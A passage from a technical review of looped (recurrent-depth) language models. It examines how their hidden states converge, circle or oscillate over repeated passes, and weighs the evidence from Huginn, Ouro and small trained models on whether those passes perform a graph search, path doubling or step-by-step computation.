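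Circling causes a similar problem. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a model about the size of GPT-2 with three separate loops in its middle layers. Within each loop, the steps became much smaller over the first five to ten passes. The cosine between consecutive steps levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.65, so the path kept turning by roughly 50 to 60 degrees on each pass. The state moved much further between loops than in a single pass.

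Pappone and colleagues conclude that loops make fine adjustments while the sequence of different layers makes the large changes. Their evidence comes from one small model, and they didn't test what the adjustments do.

A program that stops the loop once the steps are short can stop too early if the state is still circling. In this model, a loose threshold on step length made the predictions noticeably worse. Pappone and colleagues instead stopped when two successive steps were nearly the same, twice in a row. Loosening the threshold for this second rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. The rule would fail for a steady drift, where the steps are all the same but the state is still moving.

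Geiping and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the predictions after successive passes instead of the states. With that rule, Huginn needed 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so long runs of passes are not unique to calculation. Comparing predictions takes more time because the model has to produce them after every pass, and it shows only that the answer has stopped changing for the moment.

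### Slow oscillations

A state that does settle may take a long time to do so if one part of it oscillates. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, divide the displacement from a fixed point into a slowly oscillating part, u, and the rest, w. Near the fixed point, one pass changes them as follows:

next u = S × u

next w = A × w + B × u

Here S and A describe how each part changes by itself, and B describes how strongly the oscillation disturbs the rest. Suppose the oscillation shrinks by a factor r on each pass and the rest would shrink faster if left alone. Park and Rusch prove that the rest then shrinks only at the slower rate, because the oscillation keeps disturbing it. The number of passes it needs to come within a tolerance δ of the fixed point, and stay there, is approximately

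log(1/δ) / (−log r)

plus an amount that stays bounded as the tolerance gets smaller. For a tolerance of 0.01, a decay rate of 0.9 gives 4.605 / 0.105, or about 44 passes. A rate of 0.5 gives 4.605 / 0.693, or about 7. At a rate of 1, the oscillation never dies away and the state never settles.

As an example of the disturbance, let S be −0.9, A be 0.5 and B be 0.7, with both parts starting at 1. The rest takes 38 passes to fall below 0.01, compared with 7 without the oscillation. The formula gives 44, and the difference of six is the extra amount, which depends on the starting values and on B.

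Park and Rusch tested the theory on two networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, FPRM (7 million parameters) and HRM (27 million parameters). Neither is a language model. In FPRM, the slowest part of the displacement usually flips from one side of the fixed point to the other on each pass. In HRM, it typically turns by about 4 degrees per step, so a full turn takes roughly 90 steps.

In one experiment, researchers took a state close to a correct solution, multiplied only its oscillating part by 1, ½ or 0, and then let the network run as usual. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state responded and how much sooner it settled. Removing the effect of the slowest part reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. In FPRM, removing the oscillation didn't change the answer, so at this late stage the oscillation only delayed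 settling.

Earlier in the process, oscillation seems to be useful. In a separate experiment on FPRM, Park and Rusch halved the back-and-forth part of every update from a chosen pass onwards:

| Change to the updates | Effect on final accuracy, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation halved before the answer was stable | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| The same amount of other motion removed, equally early | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
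| Oscillation halved after the answer was stable | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Damping the oscillation too early therefore harms performance on the task, although the wide interval leaves the size of the harm uncertain. In this experiment, Park and Rusch estimated the direction of the oscillation from recent updates, not from the Jacobian at the solution, so the useful early motion may differ from the motion that later causes the delay. The experiment also doesn't show what the early motion contributes.

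Some motion may have no effect on the answer. Park and Rusch built a third network, QRR, in which the state of each token has a phase, like the angle of a clock hand, that the output layers don't use. The phase can keep turning after everything that affects the answer has settled, so QRR's convergence check leaves it out. On Sudoku, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and almost all the answers it stopped on were correct. Huginn's orbits might also lie partly in directions that its closing layers don't use, but plots of the states can't show whether they do.

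The settling-time formula follows from the mathematics of repeated maps, so it would apply to a language model whose states approached a fixed point in this way. Park and Rusch did not test whether any language model has such a slow oscillation. They also analyzed only fixed points where the slowest part of the displacement oscillates, so their figures don't show how much oscillation delays looped models in general.

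### Accuracy with extra passes

Drift has a clear cost in Ouro. Yang and colleagues measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after two, four and eight passes:

| Model | 2 passes, % | 4 passes, % | 8 passes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ouro, fine-tuned on mathematics | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Ouro, fine-tuned with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 15.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

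STARS is a training method for making a loop more stable. It varies the number of passes during training and penalises the spectral radius of the Jacobian. Computing that radius exactly would take too long, so STARS multiplies the Jacobian by an estimate of the direction in which displacements grow most and penalises the length of the result. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, STARS improved accuracy at four passes and roughly halved the accuracy lost with further passes, but accuracy still fell by more than eight points between four and eight passes.

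A simpler penalty on the distance between successive states barely helped in their addition tests, as one would expect if small steps don't guarantee a fixed point.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that a model can settle on a bad state, although they regard a stable fixed point as the sign of finished reasoning. They trained one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers. When the model rescaled its state after each residual update, the state stayed within bounds and eventually settled, but accuracy fell after a few extra passes. With STARS, the same kind of model settled and remained 100 per cent accurate at every number of passes they tried.

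The retrofitted Llama is also stable but inaccurate. Extra passes do not degrade it, but it answers fewer than one in five problems correctly. FPRM, which stops when its state has nearly settled, stopped on a wrong answer in 8.9 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles.

In Huginn, extra passes help up to a point and then make little difference. Geiping and colleagues found that it needed more than 16 passes to add two- and three-digit numbers with any consistency. On a conversation benchmark, it scored 5.66 with 32 passes and 5.69 with 64, a difference well within the margin of error. We would expect this if the state had already settled, because later passes would only repeat the same computation.

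Some newer models make too few passes for any of these limits to matter. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for any one token. It applies each layer twice before moving to the next, instead of repeating a whole block. Gao and colleagues chose two passes because each additional pass requires more computation in training, and most of the benefit came from the second. They add that more passes may still be worthwhile where computation is cheap at inference.

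## Whether the iterates of recurrent-depth models carry out a search

Geiping and colleagues saw some of Huginn's states circle or drift and inferred that this motion helped the model reason. To conclude that the model is searching, one needs four premises:

1. The state changes from one pass to the next.
2. The changes correspond to candidate answers, or to nodes of a graph.
3. The passes compare those candidates or expand them into new ones.
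4. The final answer depends on that work.

Plots of the states' paths support only the first premise. Testing the second requires a way to decode the states, testing the third requires comparing successive states, and testing the fourth requires an intervention.

### Motion without search

Newton's method for square roots converges without searching. To find the square root of 10, start from a positive guess x and repeatedly replace it with

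(x + 10/x) / 2

Like Huginn's block, the method applies the same rule at every step and receives its input (the number 10) each time. It approaches a fixed point, 3.1623, from any positive starting value. But it holds only one guess at a time, so it has no alternatives to return to.

Decoding the guesses could give a different impression. Suppose the output must be 3, 4, 5 or 10, and an observer notes which option is nearest at each step:

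| Step | Guess | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3 |

The last column looks like a search that tries and rejects 10, 5 and 4 before settling on 3. The changes track candidate answers, as the second premise requires, but the calculation doesn't use the options.

An orbit may not affect the output at all. Take a state of three numbers and a block that rotates the first two by a quarter turn on each pass and copies the third:

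(1, 0, 5) → (0, 1, 5) → (−1, 0, 5) → (0, −1, 5) → (1, 0, 5)

If the output layer gives "yes" a score equal to the third number and "no" a score of zero, the probability of "yes" is 99.3 per cent after every pass, even though the state never stops circling.

Convergence isn't evidence against search either. In the two-layer construction by Zhu, Hao and colleagues, the thoughts stop changing once they contain every reachable node, so a completed breadth-first search also ends at a fixed point.

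### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (July 2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues tested whether Huginn's states contain the steps of a calculation. They prompted the model to give only the answer to arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. With 16 passes, it was right 19 per cent of the time.

Lu and colleagues decoded the state after each layer with both the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which first sends the state through Huginn's two closing layers, as the model does when it produces a word. The two methods often disagreed. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The researchers therefore used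 the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth.

Lu and colleagues then selected 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. At each pass, they ranked both digits by probability among all the tokens in the vocabulary. If Huginn multiplied and then added, 6 should have neared the top before 7. On average, both digits rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final result ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed around the sixth pass. They suggest this could be a re-evaluation of the answer, but did not investigate it.

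This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning. One pass goes through four layers, so the model could do both operations within a single pass, and the curves have only one reading per pass. The model was wrong so often that some of its 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Lu and colleagues point out that a hidden chain could be too subtle or too spread out for their lenses to detect. They didn't intervene on the states.

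Even a clear sequence from 6 to 7 would have shown a single calculation done in order, not a parallel search.

The same study shows that extra passes are a poor replacement for written steps on school mathematics. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1 per cent with four passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, and did not exceed that with up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, accuracy was 24.9 per cent under strict marking and 38.1 per cent under lenient marking.

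### Changing preferences among listed options

Cui and Ye reached a much stronger conclusion about the same model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026). They wrote 260 four-choice questions, ran Huginn for 30 passes on each, and applied the closing layers to the state after each pass. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, this shows what it would have predicted if it had stopped at that pass. They repeated each question with the options in 25 random orders and averaged the results.

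In one question, the model was told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are classified as. Its probabilities for the options started out roughly even, shifted towards "fish", and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye describe this as a general pattern, in which the model spreads its probability over the options, tentatively commits to one, and then either converges on it or reverses.

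A case counted as a reversal if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option, which became the final answer, later did the same. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52 per cent the new choice was correct.

Cui and Ye also replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. They measured how long the model explored by counting passes until its predictions had almost stopped changing for three passes in a row. They report in the abstract that exploration was 54 per cent shorter with the unrelated options. But they report in the results section that plausible options took 54 per cent more passes, which would make the reduction only about 35 per cent. When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes.

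These experiments are good evidence for the second premise, because changes in the state do change the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. It is less clear that the early spread of probability means the model is evaluating all four. If Huginn simply gave most of the probability to the first option listed in each run after two passes, averaging over 25 random orders would still give each answer about a quarter.

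A reversal can also occur without a search. Suppose a quick association gives "fish" a score of 1 from the first pass, while slower processing gives "echinoderm" a score of 2 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) after t passes:

| Pass | "Fish" | "Echinoderm" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.34 |

"Fish" leads for three passes and "echinoderm" leads after that, so this counts as a reversal, although the model did not examine and reject "fish" in any pass. The abandoned option would usually be the one most similar to the question, as Cui and Ye found. Exploration would also be shorter if the wrong options were implausible, because none of them would score high early on.

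Cases with a reversal were 34 per cent more accurate than cases without one, but the two groups may contain different kinds of questions. The breakdown of abandoned options is also puzzling, because wrong answers account for all of them: 72 per cent for the most similar, 22 for the next and 6 for the least similar. Either Huginn never reversed away from a correct answer or the figures omit those reversals, in which case we can't tell much from them about whether changing its answer helps on balance. If only wrong answers count, the most similar of the three would come up a third of the time by chance, rather than the quarter that Cui and Ye assume, but 72 per cent is still far above that.

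Choosing among listed options differs from the graph search discussed so far. The prompt supplies all four candidates and none of the decoded passes adds a new one, so they show no sign of expansion. The process most resembles best-first search, since the lead goes to whichever option currently scores highest. Cui and Ye decoded only the options, not anything the model derived from them, so their data can't show a depth-first or breadth-first order. A question about the classification of starfish may not even have a graph to search.

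The fourth premise is also untested here. Changing the options in the prompt shows that the passes respond to the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't alter the state directly.

Much of the movement in a model's scores can't affect its choice. If the scores of all four options fall by 3, none of them gains on the others. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, measured this in Huginn and Ouro, using 32 questions from each of two standard tests. After removing any shift common to all the options, they found when the leading option first matched the final answer and when its lead became larger than any change still to come. The match came earlier, on average by 22 to 34 per cent of the total number of passes. Between these two points, the scores were still changing by enough to overturn the leader in principle, but the changes favoured the leader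 or went to options too far behind to overtake it. Changing scores are therefore poor evidence that the model is revising its answer.

### Following a path one node at a time

Small looped models provide clearer evidence because researchers can train them on tasks with known intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave their models the shuffled edges of a 16-node ring and asked which node lay a certain number of hops from a starting point. They never specified the nodes in between during training. A four-layer block applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs.

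On eight-hop questions, probes of this model recovered the nodes along the path in order, at roughly one hop per pass. The first hop took about two passes, and a later pass made two hops. With an eight-layer block and only four passes, the model made several hops in a single pass. With two layers and 16 passes, two of the three runs examined reached the answer by the twelfth pass and stayed there.

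Sesodia and colleagues also ran the model on the same ring from a different starting node and copied the resulting state into the original computation. The model then completed the other walk and gave that walk's answer. In two of three runs, this always worked when they copied the state after the second pass or later. In the third, it always worked from the sixth pass. The state therefore contains the current position, later passes continue from there, and the answer depends on it.

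All four premises hold in this model, except that it never has alternatives to compare. Each node in the ring has one outgoing edge, so the frontier always contains a single node, and breadth-first and depth-first search would visit the nodes in the same order. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) reports a similar finding from swapping states in a pretrained model with added loops, and interprets the state as one program moving forward rather than a superposition of many candidates.

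The ring experiments also help explain the negative result in Huginn. In models that had learned the task, the logit lens tracked every hop in only one training run for each number of passes, whereas probes found every hop of a four-hop path in most runs. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's training may matter too, because it varied the number of passes and used ordinary text, where few problems have one correct intermediate state per step. Ouro's training may further obscure any intermediate steps, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, scored the model's next-word prediction after every pass, which rewards an early guess at the final answer.

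The number of hops per pass can vary even within one model. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped models on eight-hop walks and found that the decoded position sometimes moved one node per pass and sometimes two before it settled on the answer. They then trained a linear layer to adjust the state before one extra pass, without changing the model's weights. One adjustment made the model advance a single hop with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.2 per cent without it. Another made it advance two hops with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

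Their intervention also worked in Ouro, after light fine-tuning on stories in which people pass a letter to one another. With the intervention, the model correctly named who held the letter after eight transfers in 251 of 256 cases. Copying only the attention patterns from those runs into runs without the intervention raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248. The state entering a pass can therefore control which facts the attention heads retrieve and how far the model advances, so the number of passes doesn't measure the depth of a search.

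### Doubling the length of a path

A model that covers several hops in one pass may be using an algorithm that is neither breadth-first nor depth-first. In path doubling, every node starts with links to the nodes one hop away. Each round joins pairs of links end to end, so the links cover twice as many hops as before. On a path from v₀ to v₈, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Hops covered | Link from v₀ | Link from v₄ |
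|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | v₁ | v₅ |
| 1 | 2 | v₂ | v₆ |
| 2 | 4 | v₄ | v₈ |
| 3 | 8 | v₈ | none, as the path has ended |

The third round of path doubling joins the link from v₀ to v₄ with the link from v₄ to v₈, which earlier rounds built at the same time. Breadth-first search from v₀ would need eight rounds, because it has to reach v₄ before it can start on the second half of the path.

In the example graph from the first section, the algorithm starts with the seven pairs of nodes linked by edges. One round of doubling adds the pairs r–c, r–d, r–e and b–g, and the next adds r–g. The algorithm therefore finds g in two rounds, while a search from r would take three. It has no frontier spreading out from r, and it keeps the link from k to h, which a search from r would never reach.

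*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, uses this method to prove that logarithmic depth is enough for a looped model to decide reachability. Its rule for each pass is

reach(i, j) becomes true if, for some node k, reach(i, k) and reach(k, j) are both true

Initially, each node reaches itself and the nodes its edges lead to. One layer of the repeated block checks every combination of i, k and j, and the other checks, for each pair i and j, whether any k connects them. A graph of n nodes needs log₂ n passes, rounded up, which is 4 for the nine nodes of the example and 10 for 1,000 nodes.

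The construction needs far more memory than a continuous thought. It uses n² positions in the sequence for the pairs and n³ blank tokens for the combinations. For 1,000 nodes, that is a million positions for the pairs and a billion for the combinations.

Path doubling also makes it harder to test for a breadth-first frontier. After two rounds of doubling, the links from the root cover four hops, so a researcher who probes for nodes exactly two hops away could wrongly conclude that no search had taken place. Path doubling meets three of the four conditions for a parallel frontier, because it keeps many candidates, extends all of them and uses the results, but it doesn't expand them one hop at a time.

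Some trained models must be combining hops in a similar way. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) used a task in which each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of a letter and reads the letter after it. They prove that a one-layer block can make p such hops in about log₂ p passes. In their experiments, a one-layer model solved 99.5 per cent of 32-hop problems with six passes and 49.0 per cent with one. Six passes are too few to make 32 hops one at a time. The result fits path doubling, but they did not examine the states to see which method the model used.

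They also prove that a looped model can imitate a written chain of thought, using one pass per written step. The proof adds a blank position to the sequence for each step. A counter lets each pass fill only one blank, with the token the model writing the chain would have chosen, and the next pass uses that token as its input. A looped model could therefore carry out a greedy or depth-first search exactly as a written chain would, so repeating a block of layers does not in itself make a model search in parallel.

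### Tripling, and the cost of too many passes

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a simplified looped model learns when it has to determine which nodes in an undirected graph are connected. The model's state is a table with one entry for each pair of nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) explains that if such a table records a graph's edges and also links each node to itself, its k-th power counts the walks of length k between every pair of nodes.

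In the simplified model, each pass combines three copies of the current table, which raises it to the third power. The range therefore triples with each pass, from 1 hop to 3, 9 and 27. As in path doubling, the range grows from every node at once.

Yang and colleagues trained the model with three passes on graphs made up of separate four-node paths. With six passes, it correctly classified every pair of nodes in a graph of two 16-node paths, but it failed with fewer or more passes. Three passes cover 27 hops, more than the 15 needed to cross a 16-node path, but they leave the entries for distant nodes too weak to count as connections.

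Extra passes cause the opposite error. Training leaves the model with a slight tendency to even out the whole table, and each pass strengthens the effect. Eventually the state converges with every entry the same, so it no longer contains the result of the search, and the model classifies all nodes as connected, including those on separate paths. The model has no softmax or MLP, so the exact formula does not carry over to Huginn.

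The time a model takes to settle can still help identify its algorithm. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proposes measuring how this time grows with problem size. For paths of 8, 16 and 32 hops, a model that makes one hop per pass needs 8, 16 and 32 passes, while one that uses path doubling needs 3, 4 and 5. If the time stays the same as paths get longer, the model probably isn't working through the path step by step. This test can't distinguish a search of many branches from a walk along one, because both take one pass per hop.

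### Swapping the states of continuous thoughts

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (September 2026), Cheng and Zhang intervened on the hidden states of models working on graphs that do branch. They trained small four-layer models from scratch, using continuous thoughts like Coconut's. They did not test looped models and leave open whether such models would learn the same method.

Cheng and Zhang used a version of ProsQA without the superficial clues that could give away the answer in the longer test problems. They trained the models on questions of three to six hops and tested them on questions of seven to twelve. The latent models learned only from the questions and final answers. They did best on the longer questions, while a model trained to write out the shortest path did worst, despite its high accuracy on shorter ones. That model tended to choose its first step by how many edges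 led into and out of each node.

Most of the analysis concerns a latent model that produces six thoughts and has to answer from them without access to the question. Cheng and Zhang built pairs of graphs that differed in only two edges. Swapping the destinations of those edges moved the root's path onto the other chain, so the other candidate became the right answer. They ran the model on both graphs, copied one thought from the second run into the first, and let the model compute the remaining thoughts.

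If the thoughts carry a forward search, a copied thought should change the answer only if the search has already passed the swapped edges, because otherwise the later thoughts will follow the original graph. The results matched this prediction. Copying an early thought changed the answer when the swapped edges were near the root, but only later thoughts did when the edges were further away. The pattern was less clear in a latent model that could look back at the question, and it was absent in a model with pause tokens.

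The model has six thoughts for up to twelve hops, so some thoughts must cover more than one hop. Each thought passes through four layers, which makes this possible. Accuracy barely changed when Cheng and Zhang used five or seven thoughts. They describe the process as a soft loop because it moves forward through the graph without a fixed number of hops per thought.

An attention head in the last layer matches the current thought to the sources of edges and retrieves their targets, much as the second layer does in the construction by Zhu, Hao and colleagues. The MLP in the same layer then helps add those targets to the next thought. When only 8 of the 20 attention heads and MLPs were kept active during the latent steps, the model made the same choice in about 91 per cent of the longer questions.

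This is strong evidence that the model carries a search forward through its thoughts and uses the result, but weaker evidence that one thought contains many branches. Similarities between thoughts do follow similarities between breadth-first frontiers. However, the swaps move the search from one chain to another without testing whether a thought holds several alternatives at once. Each test graph also has only two main chains, with five side nodes per chain in eight-hop questions and one in twelve-hop questions, so a thought that held just a few nodes at a time could be enough to solve the longest problems.
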